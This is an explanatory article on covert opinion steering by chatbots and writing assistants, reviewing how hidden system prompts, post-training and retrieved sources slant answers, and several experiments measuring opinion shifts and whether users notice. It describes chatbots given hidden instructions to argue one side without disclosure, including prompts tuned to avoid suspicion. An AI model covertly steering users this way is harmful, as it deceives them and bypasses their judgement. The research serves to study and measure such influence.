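# Covert opinion steering by chatbots and the ethics of testing it on people

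## What covert steering is and how a change of opinion is measured

Covert steering is influence by a chatbot or AI writing tool that favours one side of a question without disclosing it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary prose. Some 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, whom Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. If a chatbot favours one side, few of its users can easily notice. Testing whether this sways them is difficult, because warning people about it may change how they respond.

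### An invented conversation

Suppose that a tenant, Maria, asks a chatbot how to pay off a credit card on a tight budget. The chatbot sensibly advises her to list her fixed costs, pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first and save a little each month. It then adds that rent is her largest fixed cost and that a national cap on rent rises would make it predictable. Both statements are true, but the reply leaves out the usual objection that landlords build and let fewer homes under a cap. Maria did not ask about rent policy, and she cannot see that the company behind the chatbot has instructed it to argue for a cap whenever housing comes up.

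This is persuasion in the broad sense, an attempt to change what someone thinks or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* and distinguish two kinds. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. The chatbot would have been exploiting Maria's fear if it had told her that she would be homeless by spring without a cap. Inventing a study would have been deception, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. On their account, manipulation does some harm in the process itself, even if Maria ends up with a good opinion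 about rent, and honest argument can still lead someone to a bad result. They concede that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame the client at the same time.

The reply that Maria got is hard to classify. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The reply meets that definition because Maria can check both sentences, but she cannot see why she was given those reasons and no others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, which probably covers the reply. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's 2024 definitions, adds that rational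 persuasion relies on transparent goals, and the goal behind a hidden instruction is not transparent.

Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition by Daniel Susser and co-authors that makes covertness essential, and note that another philosopher, Klenk, has offered counterexamples. An open guilt trip seems to be one, since the target sees what is happening and gives in anyway. It is therefore safer to keep the two ideas separate, because a reply can be covert without clearly being manipulative, or manipulative without clearly being covert. "Covert" refers to what the user does not know about the slant, and "manipulative" to the way the influence bypasses the user's judgement.

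Researchers have given covert steering several names. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of a writing assistant with a built-in opinion. Later work uses the term "stealth" persuasion. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "covert political bias" to mean that a model treats matching topics from the left and the right unequally, for instance by adding caveats to only one of them. This bias can be unintentional, and it is seldom noticeable in a single reply.

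Framing is one means of covert steering. It presents the same facts so that one value or aspect stands out. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received and contained controversial claims. Whichever half of the sentence comes last affects how the whole sentence reads. A chatbot could tell Maria that a cap would protect nine tenants in ten from a steep rise, or that it would leave one in ten exposed.

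Behavioural priming is a different claim, that an incidental cue changes what people do later without their seeing any connection. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) describes the typical cue as "superficially unrelated to the task". In a famous 1996 experiment, people exposed to the stereotype of old age walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat it in *Behavioral Priming*. The equivalent for Maria would be seeing a photograph of an eviction notice in the corner of the screen and giving more to a tenants' charity a week later. Many such findings have failed to replicate. Word priming is a separate effect, in which reading "doctor" helps a person recognise "nurse" faster. *Priming of Social Distance?* calls it unquestionably robust. The two sentences about rent are not priming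 of either sort, because Maria knows she is reading an argument.

### Where a slant can enter

The company's instruction to Maria's chatbot would normally sit in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users do not usually see. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wrote such an instruction for an experiment with 3,160 people. Under the heading "Private confidential goals", it made the model a proponent or an opponent of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The model was to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes or poverty and add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. If no opening came, it was not to raise the subject. Each participant's chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The comparison group's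 chatbot had the same prompt without this passage. An operator can add this kind of slant with a paragraph of text, aim it at chosen users and delete it the next day.

Post-training is a second way to steer opinion covertly, and it leaves no paragraph of instructions to find. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then train it further to shape how it behaves in conversation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small open models before and after this further training. They described clashes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably, so a model with a real preference would have to switch its answer. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear lean on China before post-training, but favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction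 the developer's home country would suggest. Seven tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, so only the Qwen result is hard to attribute to chance. The test measured sympathy for countries, and its results may not carry over to policies like rent caps. It could also have missed preferences that the earlier versions held but did not show in a forced choice.

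The third way to slant a chatbot's answers is through the sources it retrieves. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so someone with no access to the model can still influence what it says. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. He put a page of questions and answers on his campaign website, and later saw chatbots connect his personal history to his policy goals. According to The Jerusalem Post, a consulting firm pitched a broader plan to a candidate for governor of Massachusetts. It proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on sites they already cite, and repeated changes until their answers matched the candidate's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, and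 the account gives no evidence that it adopted the plan.

Small sites can have wide reach this way. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report tests in which ChatGPT cited a tiny, largely automated site, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. This is evidence of the site's reach but doesn't show slant. Models also favour some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among three articles on the same event from left, centre and right outlets, sometimes with the outlets' names swapped. Most preferred the left-leaning and centrist names regardless of the content, and an instruction to avoid bias did little to change that.

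### From a shift in opinion to a number

Suppose Maria comes to support rent caps more over a month. Her chatbot may have changed her mind, or a rent increase may have. To separate the chatbot's effect from other influences, researchers randomly assign people either to the slanted chatbot or to a control group without it. With enough people, rent increases and news stories affect both groups about equally, so a final difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the slant.

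The effect a study measures depends on what its control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues asked 10,101 participants to mark their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, had some of them discuss the topic with a model for at least five exchanges, and then asked again. The control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures how much more a conversation changes belief than one-sided reading does. In the basic-income experiment, the control group used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction, which isolates the effect of the instruction.

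Researchers usually measure opinions on an attitude scale, often with five points from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Here is an invented result for rent caps, with 1,000 people in each group.

| Answer | Points | Control group | Slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 1 | 120 | 90 |
| Oppose | 2 | 240 | 240 |
| Neither | 3 | 280 | 270 |
| Support | 4 | 240 | 260 |
| Strongly support | 5 | 120 | 140 |
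| Average | | 3.00 | 3.12 |

The effect is 0.12 scale points, as if 120 of every 1,000 people had each moved up one step. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the control group's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ. The SD is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. The control group's SD is 1.2 points, so the effect is 0.12 ÷ 1.2 = 0.10 SD.

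The effect can be expressed as a share of votes by counting everyone who answered 4 or 5 as a yes. The control group has 360 of them and the other group 400, so support rises from 36% to 40%, or 4 percentage points. This figure is fragile because it changes only when people cross from "neither" to "support", and in the example 40 of the 120 steps crossed that line. If all 120 had, the same 0.12 points would have meant a rise of 12 percentage points, and if none had, support would not have changed. An effect in SDs has a different weakness, which is that the same movement in points looks larger on an issue where people mostly agree, because the SD is smaller.

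Velez and colleagues report their main result in all three units. Eight weeks with the slanted chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale and about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. One openly persuasive conversation on the same subject moved it by 0.36 SD, 0.49 points and 21 percentage points. For the slanted chatbot, the 95% confidence interval on the vote runs from 1.6 percentage points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so the vote figure alone does not establish an effect. The SD figure is more precise, partly because it averages three questions and uses every step of the scale, while the vote figure uses one question and a single cutoff, but its interval only just reaches zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, Simon reads an average shift of about 10 points as the distance from mild opposition to a lukewarm view, well short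 of conversion.

### Being assigned and being reached

Some people assigned a slanted chatbot will never see its slant. Suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 people in the invented study say anything that gives the chatbot a chance to argue for rent caps. The group's average still rises by 0.12 points, which is the effect of being assigned to the treatment, or the intent-to-treat effect. If the other 500 never saw an argument for rent caps, the whole rise must have come from the 500 who did. Their average rise was 0.12 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24 points, or 0.20 SD, which is the effect of receiving the treatment.

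People who encountered the argument can't simply be compared with those who did not, because people who bring up money and housing differ from people who ask about football, and may have been changing their minds anyway. Dividing the effect of assignment by the share reached keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it requires two assumptions. Assignment must affect opinion only through the arguments people encounter, and it must not keep anyone from an argument they would otherwise have encountered. In the basic-income experiment, assignment raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, and the effect on those reached was 0.068 SD, twice the 0.034 SD for everyone assigned. The smaller number is the one to use for judging what a company could achieve across all its users, and the larger one for judging how the argument affects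 a person who reads it.

This is also why the setting of a study matters. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, assign them a task such as a conversation on a set topic, and question them before or after it. Nearly everyone receives the treatment, so the two effects are almost the same. A field experiment changes something at random in people's ordinary surroundings and measures the result there, so the result also reflects all the ways a message can fail to reach people. Shanks and Vadillo describe a scheme by the economists Harrison and List that calls a field experiment "natural" when it takes place where people would be doing the task anyway and they do not know they are in a study. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues only partly fits this description. Participants used the chatbot for their own purposes over eight weeks, but they had signed up, and the researchers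 paid them for each week with at least ten conversations.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

The more natural an experiment is, the less its participants know about it, which raises questions for an ethics committee. The committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, normally reviews research on people before it begins. It considers whether the risks are reasonable and whether participants will have a fair chance to refuse. Informed consent means that participants agree to take part after researchers have told them what the study involves and what its risks are. The law on when researchers may do without it varies. Deception means misleading participants about the study or, in a wider sense, withholding its real purpose. Debriefing means telling them afterwards what was hidden and why. Studies of covert steering almost always need some concealment, but they can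 limit it in different ways. Participants in the basic-income experiment agreed beforehand to the "possibility of exposure to persuasive information", and the review offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, a status that American rules give to some low-risk research. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics, and ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it.

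## The view that chatbots change minds without people noticing

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, thinks a slanted AI tool can change what people believe while they think it is only helping them. "It's the subtlest of manipulations," he says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. He and his collaborators worry that because huge numbers of people write and talk with the same few models, a small push in one direction could change a whole population's views on a policy, though they do not claim that any one user's views change much. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted a model and compared its users with people who had a neutral model or none.

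### A writing assistant with an opinion

The idea goes back to an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell, with Naaman and three other researchers. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* starts from the finding that defaults change behaviour, since people tend to keep the preset option. The researchers reasoned that a writing tool could change opinions in the same way, by making some views easier to express than others. Anyone can see a default on a form, but users, regulators and even developers may not notice an opinion in a language model, which the developers may have put there by accident.

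The researchers recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each saw a mock Reddit discussion page and had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept its words one at a time by pressing a key, ask for a new suggestion or keep typing.

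The assistant favoured social media for 508 people and opposed it for 491. To produce the slant, the researchers inserted a hidden instruction before the participant's text. They added a second just before the participant's latest sentence, because the model's suggestions otherwise tended to agree with anyone who argued firmly for the other side. With this method, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side.

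Five hundred other people, also paid, then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The "twice as likely" figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably a ratio of odds rather than percentages. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, applied the figure to whole paragraphs, but the judges rated single sentences.

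The survey that followed is better evidence of changed minds than the slanted posts, because the model wrote some of the posts' text. When asked whether social media is good for society, 35% of the unaided writers said yes, against 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD in favour of social media, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 SD against. Having an assistant could not by itself explain movement in both directions.

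Laziness is a rival explanation, since people paid $1.50 for a six-minute task have a reason to accept whatever the model suggests. It explains part of the effect on the writing. The slant was strongest in posts finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.34 SD in those that took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the model's help and took only 11.5% entirely from it, and about one in four accepted no suggestions. Few participants seemed to be playing along with the researchers, since only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about.

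A larger gap in the experiment is that it did not measure participants' opinions beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues feared that people who had stated an opinion would feel bound to it, so they asked participants at the end to recall what they had thought at the start. Those recollections also differed depending on the assistant, by 0.14 SD. People may have misremembered their old opinion to fit the new one, which is what we would expect if the assistant had influenced them without their noticing. The groups may also have differed slightly from the beginning, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

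The researchers chose social media as the topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and they made the assistant more one-sided than most products would be. They surveyed people in the same session and judged that the shift in opinion would probably be short-lived and no larger than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes. They also argued that a single session understates the danger, because real users would use a slanted tool repeatedly, other people would read what they wrote with it, and later models would be trained on that text. These arguments are plausible, but a single session cannot show whether small pushes add up, and eight weeks of them changed opinion very little in the basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues.

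### Two larger experiments with autocomplete

Naaman told Scientific American that the group returned to the subject because deliberate bias in AI products had become "a very plausible scenario". Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, led the new work, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and their design resolves several of the doubts about the first study.

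*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first of the two experiments, in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote alone. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to disguise the purpose.

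People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. That is a large effect for this field. One openly persuasive conversation had about the same effect in the basic-income experiment, though on a different topic.

The fixed list was a test of whether the arguments alone were enough, and its readers' opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from leading people to put the slanted view into their own writing. The comparison supports this, but some of the extra effect may come from seeing the arguments more often and giving them more attention, rather than from writing as such. People read a list once and can skim it, while the assistant's suggestions keep appearing when they are stuck for words.

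Around 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet Dolan reports that their opinions also shifted, which complicates the explanation. They may have responded to the suggestions in their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. But these people chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may differ from the control group. If they refused because they disagreed, as people who disagreed with the assistant tended to do in the 2023 experiment, they would have started further from its position, and the true shift would be larger than it appears. The true shift would be smaller if they were confident writers who already liked tests.

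In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so they no longer had to rely on memory. They assigned each of 1,097 people one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who saw these suggestions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's opinions stayed the same. Warning people about the slant did not reduce the shift.

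This is the best evidence for the view. It covered several topics on which people already had opinions, recorded each person's starting opinion, and did not always slant the tool toward the same political side. But participants wrote about a subject the researchers picked, with a tool that argued one way throughout. The final survey also came soon after the writing, and someone who has just spent several minutes defending fracking may report a matching opinion, then return to their earlier view within days. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effect and do not know whether it lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

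### Partisan chatbots as teachers and advisers

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want information or advice, not help with an essay. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested that situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen, without using party names or words such as "conservative". Participants could ask whatever they liked but had to send at least three messages per task, and they sent five on average.

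In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics. Conservatives tend to support one topic, either covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage) or a foreign policy that ignores allies' wishes. Liberals tend to support the other, either a 1900 law against trafficking in wildlife and plants or zoning for apartment buildings. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about each topic before and after the conversation.

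On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of shifting further in favour, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. (These odds are converted from the published regression coefficients.) The liberal chatbot cut the odds by more than half for both Democrats and Republicans. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of shifting against, again in both parties. The other three of the eight comparisons showed no reliable difference. Republicans did not move further towards conservative positions when the conservative chatbot argued for them, probably because they already held them. The liberal chatbot added nothing on the liberal topics, where even the neutral chatbot had moved both parties in favour. A plain account of a wildlife law seems to win support for it.

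The topics don't really allow Fisher and colleagues to conclude that these results challenge research in which political beliefs resist change. Depending on party and topic, between 53% and 75% of participants had no prior knowledge of what they were rating. Before the conversation they could answer that they did not know enough to say, which the researchers placed at the middle of the scale. Afterwards they no longer had that option and had to take a side. Much of the measured change therefore came from people forming a first opinion from a single one-sided source, rather than giving up a conviction. That is still a realistic risk, since people do ask chatbots about things they have never heard of.

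The other task comes closer to testing convictions. Participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, welfare and services for military veterans. They proposed a split, submitted it to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. On average, Democrats with a conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans with a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4.

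These are changes from the first proposal to the last, and people with the neutral adviser also revised their budgets. Compared with that group, 12 of the 16 combinations of party, slant and sector show a statistically significant difference. The combinations are not independent, because money added to one sector has to come out of another, but the pattern is too regular to be chance. Fisher says in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* that "people were more likely to mirror the model's bias" whatever their party.

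It is less clear how far this amounts to covert influence. The task invited people to seek feedback and then decide again, and 48% of them asked the chatbot what it thought. People ordinarily take advice from advisers, and no real money was at stake. But the participants did not know that the chatbot had instructions to favour two of the four sectors whatever they proposed. Their position was similar to that of someone who asks a financial adviser for help without knowing that the adviser earns a commission. Fisher and colleagues, like the other researchers, measured the result immediately, so they cannot say whether anyone would have divided the money the same way a month later.

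### The defence budget and the people who moved the other way

In the experiments above, a slanted model could influence people through the facts it included. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether framing alone could influence people when the facts were held constant. They chose American defence spending, on which many people have settled views. Participants rated their preference on an eight-point scale from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase, exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and rated it again. One chatbot argued for cuts and one for more spending, both by appealing to fiscal responsibility, and the third stayed neutral. All three were supposed to give the same accurate information about the budget.

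The design does not isolate framing as well as Wise and colleagues suggest. The instructions for both slanted chatbots said "Persuasively convince the user", while those for the neutral one ruled out persuasion, so the groups differed in how hard the chatbot pushed as well as in its values. The slanted chatbots also made different points, because they composed their own replies, though both may have been accurate throughout. The one arguing for cuts talked about schools and health care, while the one arguing for more spending talked about jobs and technology.

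Adding up the published counts for conservatives, moderates and liberals gives the following picture.

| Chatbot | People | Raised their rating | Kept it | Lowered it | Reported average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for less spending | 99 | 20 | 47 | 32 | −0.44 |
| Neutral | 122 | 24 | 81 | 17 | −0.25 |
| Argued for more spending | 115 | 47 | 51 | 17 | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot arguing for more spending raised average support reliably more than the neutral one, by 0.43 points. Support seems to have fallen by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot arguing for cuts, but it also fell by 0.25 points after neutral conversations, and the difference could easily be chance. Without the neutral group, the researchers would have attributed the whole fall to the chatbot. Separate ratings for "national security" did not differ reliably between the groups, so any effect was narrow.

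The counts are more favourable, with both slanted chatbots drawing roughly twice as many people to their side as the neutral one did. But the counts and the averages cannot both be right. If 24 people in the neutral group went up and only 17 went down, those 17 would have had to fall by more than three points each to pull the average down by a quarter of a point, and the reported standard deviation is too small for that. The direction of the overall result may stay the same after a correction, but there is little reason to trust the reported sizes.

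Wise and colleagues put most weight on the people who resisted. They report a "backfire effect", meaning that an argument from opposing values drove some people further the other way. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives in the neutral group, where nobody argued against them, and that difference is well within chance.

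The liberal half of the claim is weaker still. The researchers count 32 of the 62 liberals who met the chatbot arguing for more spending as cases of backfire, but these 32 kept the same rating rather than moving away from the chatbot's position. Only 7 lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than in the neutral group. Several liberals did argue fiercely, and some hardening may have gone unrecorded because many started at or near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Across all participants, the share who moved against a slanted chatbot was almost the same as the share who moved in that direction after a neutral conversation, at about 20% for one slant and 14 to 15% for the other.

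Dropout adds another uncertainty. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people but analysed only 336, because the other 178 lost their connection, sent fewer than six messages or did not finish the survey. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people leave them for the same reasons. If some conservatives quit early because the chatbot arguing for cuts annoyed them, their absence would make that chatbot look more persuasive and any backlash look smaller. Wise and colleagues do not break the losses down by chatbot, so we cannot tell whether this happened. With a third of the sample gone, it would not take many such people to change the findings.

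### How the researchers measured noticing

"Without noticing" can mean that users don't see that the chatbot is slanted, or that they see the slant but don't realise it has affected them. The researchers studied both by asking questions at the end of the session, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Wise and colleagues did not ask this question. They write that participants generally trusted the chatbot and often treated it as a neutral aide, but the conversations they quote include people who clearly felt pushed. One told the chatbot they were "still not convinced", and another swore at it.

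In the 2023 co-writing experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's opinion disagreed, as did 30% of those who held the opposite one. These low figures are the main basis for the claim that people don't notice the slant. However, the statement combines two judgments, and someone can see that every suggestion praises social media and still find each one reasonable. The wording is also mild and doesn't mention that the tool might favor one side.

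Fisher and colleagues asked participants outright whether the models were "biased in any way". Of the people who had talked to a partisan chatbot, 54% said that they probably or definitely were. The researchers find this alarmingly low, but it might be too high for a company that wants to steer people secretly. Some people will say yes whatever they have seen. In the published counts, 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot (15%) called it biased, so a real slant raised suspicion from 15% to 54%. These chatbots were playing radicals, and a gentler slant would presumably be harder to spot.

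Unnoticed influence is harder to establish than an unnoticed slant. In the 2023 experiment, participants rated whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its opinion agreed that it had, compared with about 20% of those who did not share its opinion. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence, but many of those who denied being influenced may have been correct. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points, which is smaller than the share who reported some influence. That figure would not capture smaller shifts in opinion, and the effect on the writing was larger, but the results do not identify a group of people who changed their minds without knowing it.

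The 2026 experiments are stronger evidence because the shift was bigger. Most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had affected their thinking. An average shift of half a point would require half of all users to move one step on the scale, or a quarter of them to move two, so some of those who denied any influence had probably moved. They may have noticed the change, however. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and one explanation she offered was that people consciously adjusted their stated attitude to fit what they had just written. Such people might not have changed their minds at all.

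Fisher and colleagues compared people who saw the slant with people who missed it, which is the most direct check, and found no significant difference in how far the two groups moved on either task. The test is weak because each group had only about a hundred people, and those who spotted the bias may have received cruder replies. If the result holds up, people who recognise a slanted chatbot are about as easy to move as people who think it is fair, so noticing matters less than Naaman's phrase implies.

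## The view that covert steering does little in ordinary use

Most participants in those experiments wrote or talked about a subject the researchers had picked. In ordinary use, Maria can get help with a credit card without having to discuss rent caps. Velez and colleagues, of Columbia and Yale, argue that ordinary users seldom give a chatbot a chance to steer them, and that whatever steering it can do without arousing suspicion barely changes their opinions.

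Their argument rests on an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which must happen before the message can change someone's mind. A survey experiment guarantees that people receive the message and measures whether they accept it. One of the three, Joshua Kalla, had already applied the distinction to chatbots with Zhongren Chen and others, in a framework that includes the cost of reaching voters as well as the effect on those reached. Simon reports their estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On these figures a campaign would save between a quarter and a half of its costs, which is useful but not revolutionary, though Simon calls such persuasion "dirt cheap" in theory.

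### A chatbot for people's own purposes

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers wanted to imitate a familiar assistant, since people may believe one more readily than an unfamiliar one they meet in a survey. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search, voice and a phone app. People who already used another chatbot could import a file of their preferences and instructions. For four weeks, participants got used to the new chatbot while the researchers paid them for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

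The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income. Another 1,106 had the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups chatted about autumn. The 632 people's results show what a standard survey experiment would have found with the same kind of people and the same questions.

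Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a topic on which covert steering would have a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas. It also comes up naturally when people talk about jobs, money or automation. An AI company might want to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

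The researchers also put a lot of work into the hidden instruction. With their first draft, the model brought up basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations (20%) when it was supposed to support the policy and in 2 of 40 (5%) when it was supposed to oppose it. After they revised the wording with an optimisation program, the rates were 30% and 23%. During the experiment, another model checked each mention of basic income, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

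The models were able to persuade people in a separate test with 1,000 participants. One open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could choose instead.

### Few openings, even with help

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the steered group to see basic income mentioned at least once. After five weeks, only a third had, so on 9 September they added an economics story to the daily news digest. A week later, they added suggested conversation topics about the economy or personal finance to the home page. All three groups saw both additions. By the end, 60% of the steered group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

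So 40% never encountered the message, even though the researchers paid people to use the chatbot every week and rearranged the home page to create openings for the topic. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or about two per person over eight weeks. Some of those mentions did little to support the assigned side. When the model was assigned to oppose the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubts. It argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person.

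A less cautious instruction, to raise the subject unprompted, would have reached everyone on the first day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims reached many people, but they also made the news. An operator who wants to stay hidden has to wait for users to raise the subject themselves, and most subjects rarely come up.

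### Eight weeks against one conversation

Covert steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the open conversation. The covert effect is about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how much people like a candidate.

The effect of the steering also showed no sign of building up. Participants answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys, and the differences between the steered group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none distinguishable from zero. This counts against the worry that small pushes accumulate with repeated use. But the typical participant received too few pushes for a thorough test, and many of those pushes came in the last three weeks.

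The gap between the two effects is partly due to people the message never reached. But those it did reach moved by only about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the 51-point rise in exposure would have moved the steered group by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. Limited exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

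Forgetting probably explains part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but someone in the steered group might have read two sentences about basic income in August and answered the final survey at the end of September. Velez and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey. In this group, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole sample. It fell to 0.087 SD when the researchers extended the window to seven days. These figures are only suggestive, because respondents ended up in the group through their own choice of what to talk about. If the figures are roughly right, fading accounts for another factor of two, and the weakness of the message accounts for the remaining factor of about two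 and a half.

In the covert chats, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. They were also part of an answer about something else, and a person who has asked how to word a job application has little reason to think much about a remark on cash payments. Velez and colleagues suggest that such a remark is a much weaker treatment than the long, fact-filled arguments that persuade people in survey experiments.

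The tenfold figure compares a fresh effect with one that had partly faded, so it overstates how much more an open conversation achieves in the long run. The researchers had planned to repeat the final survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD effect remained, but they cancelled the repeat because the covert effect was so small.

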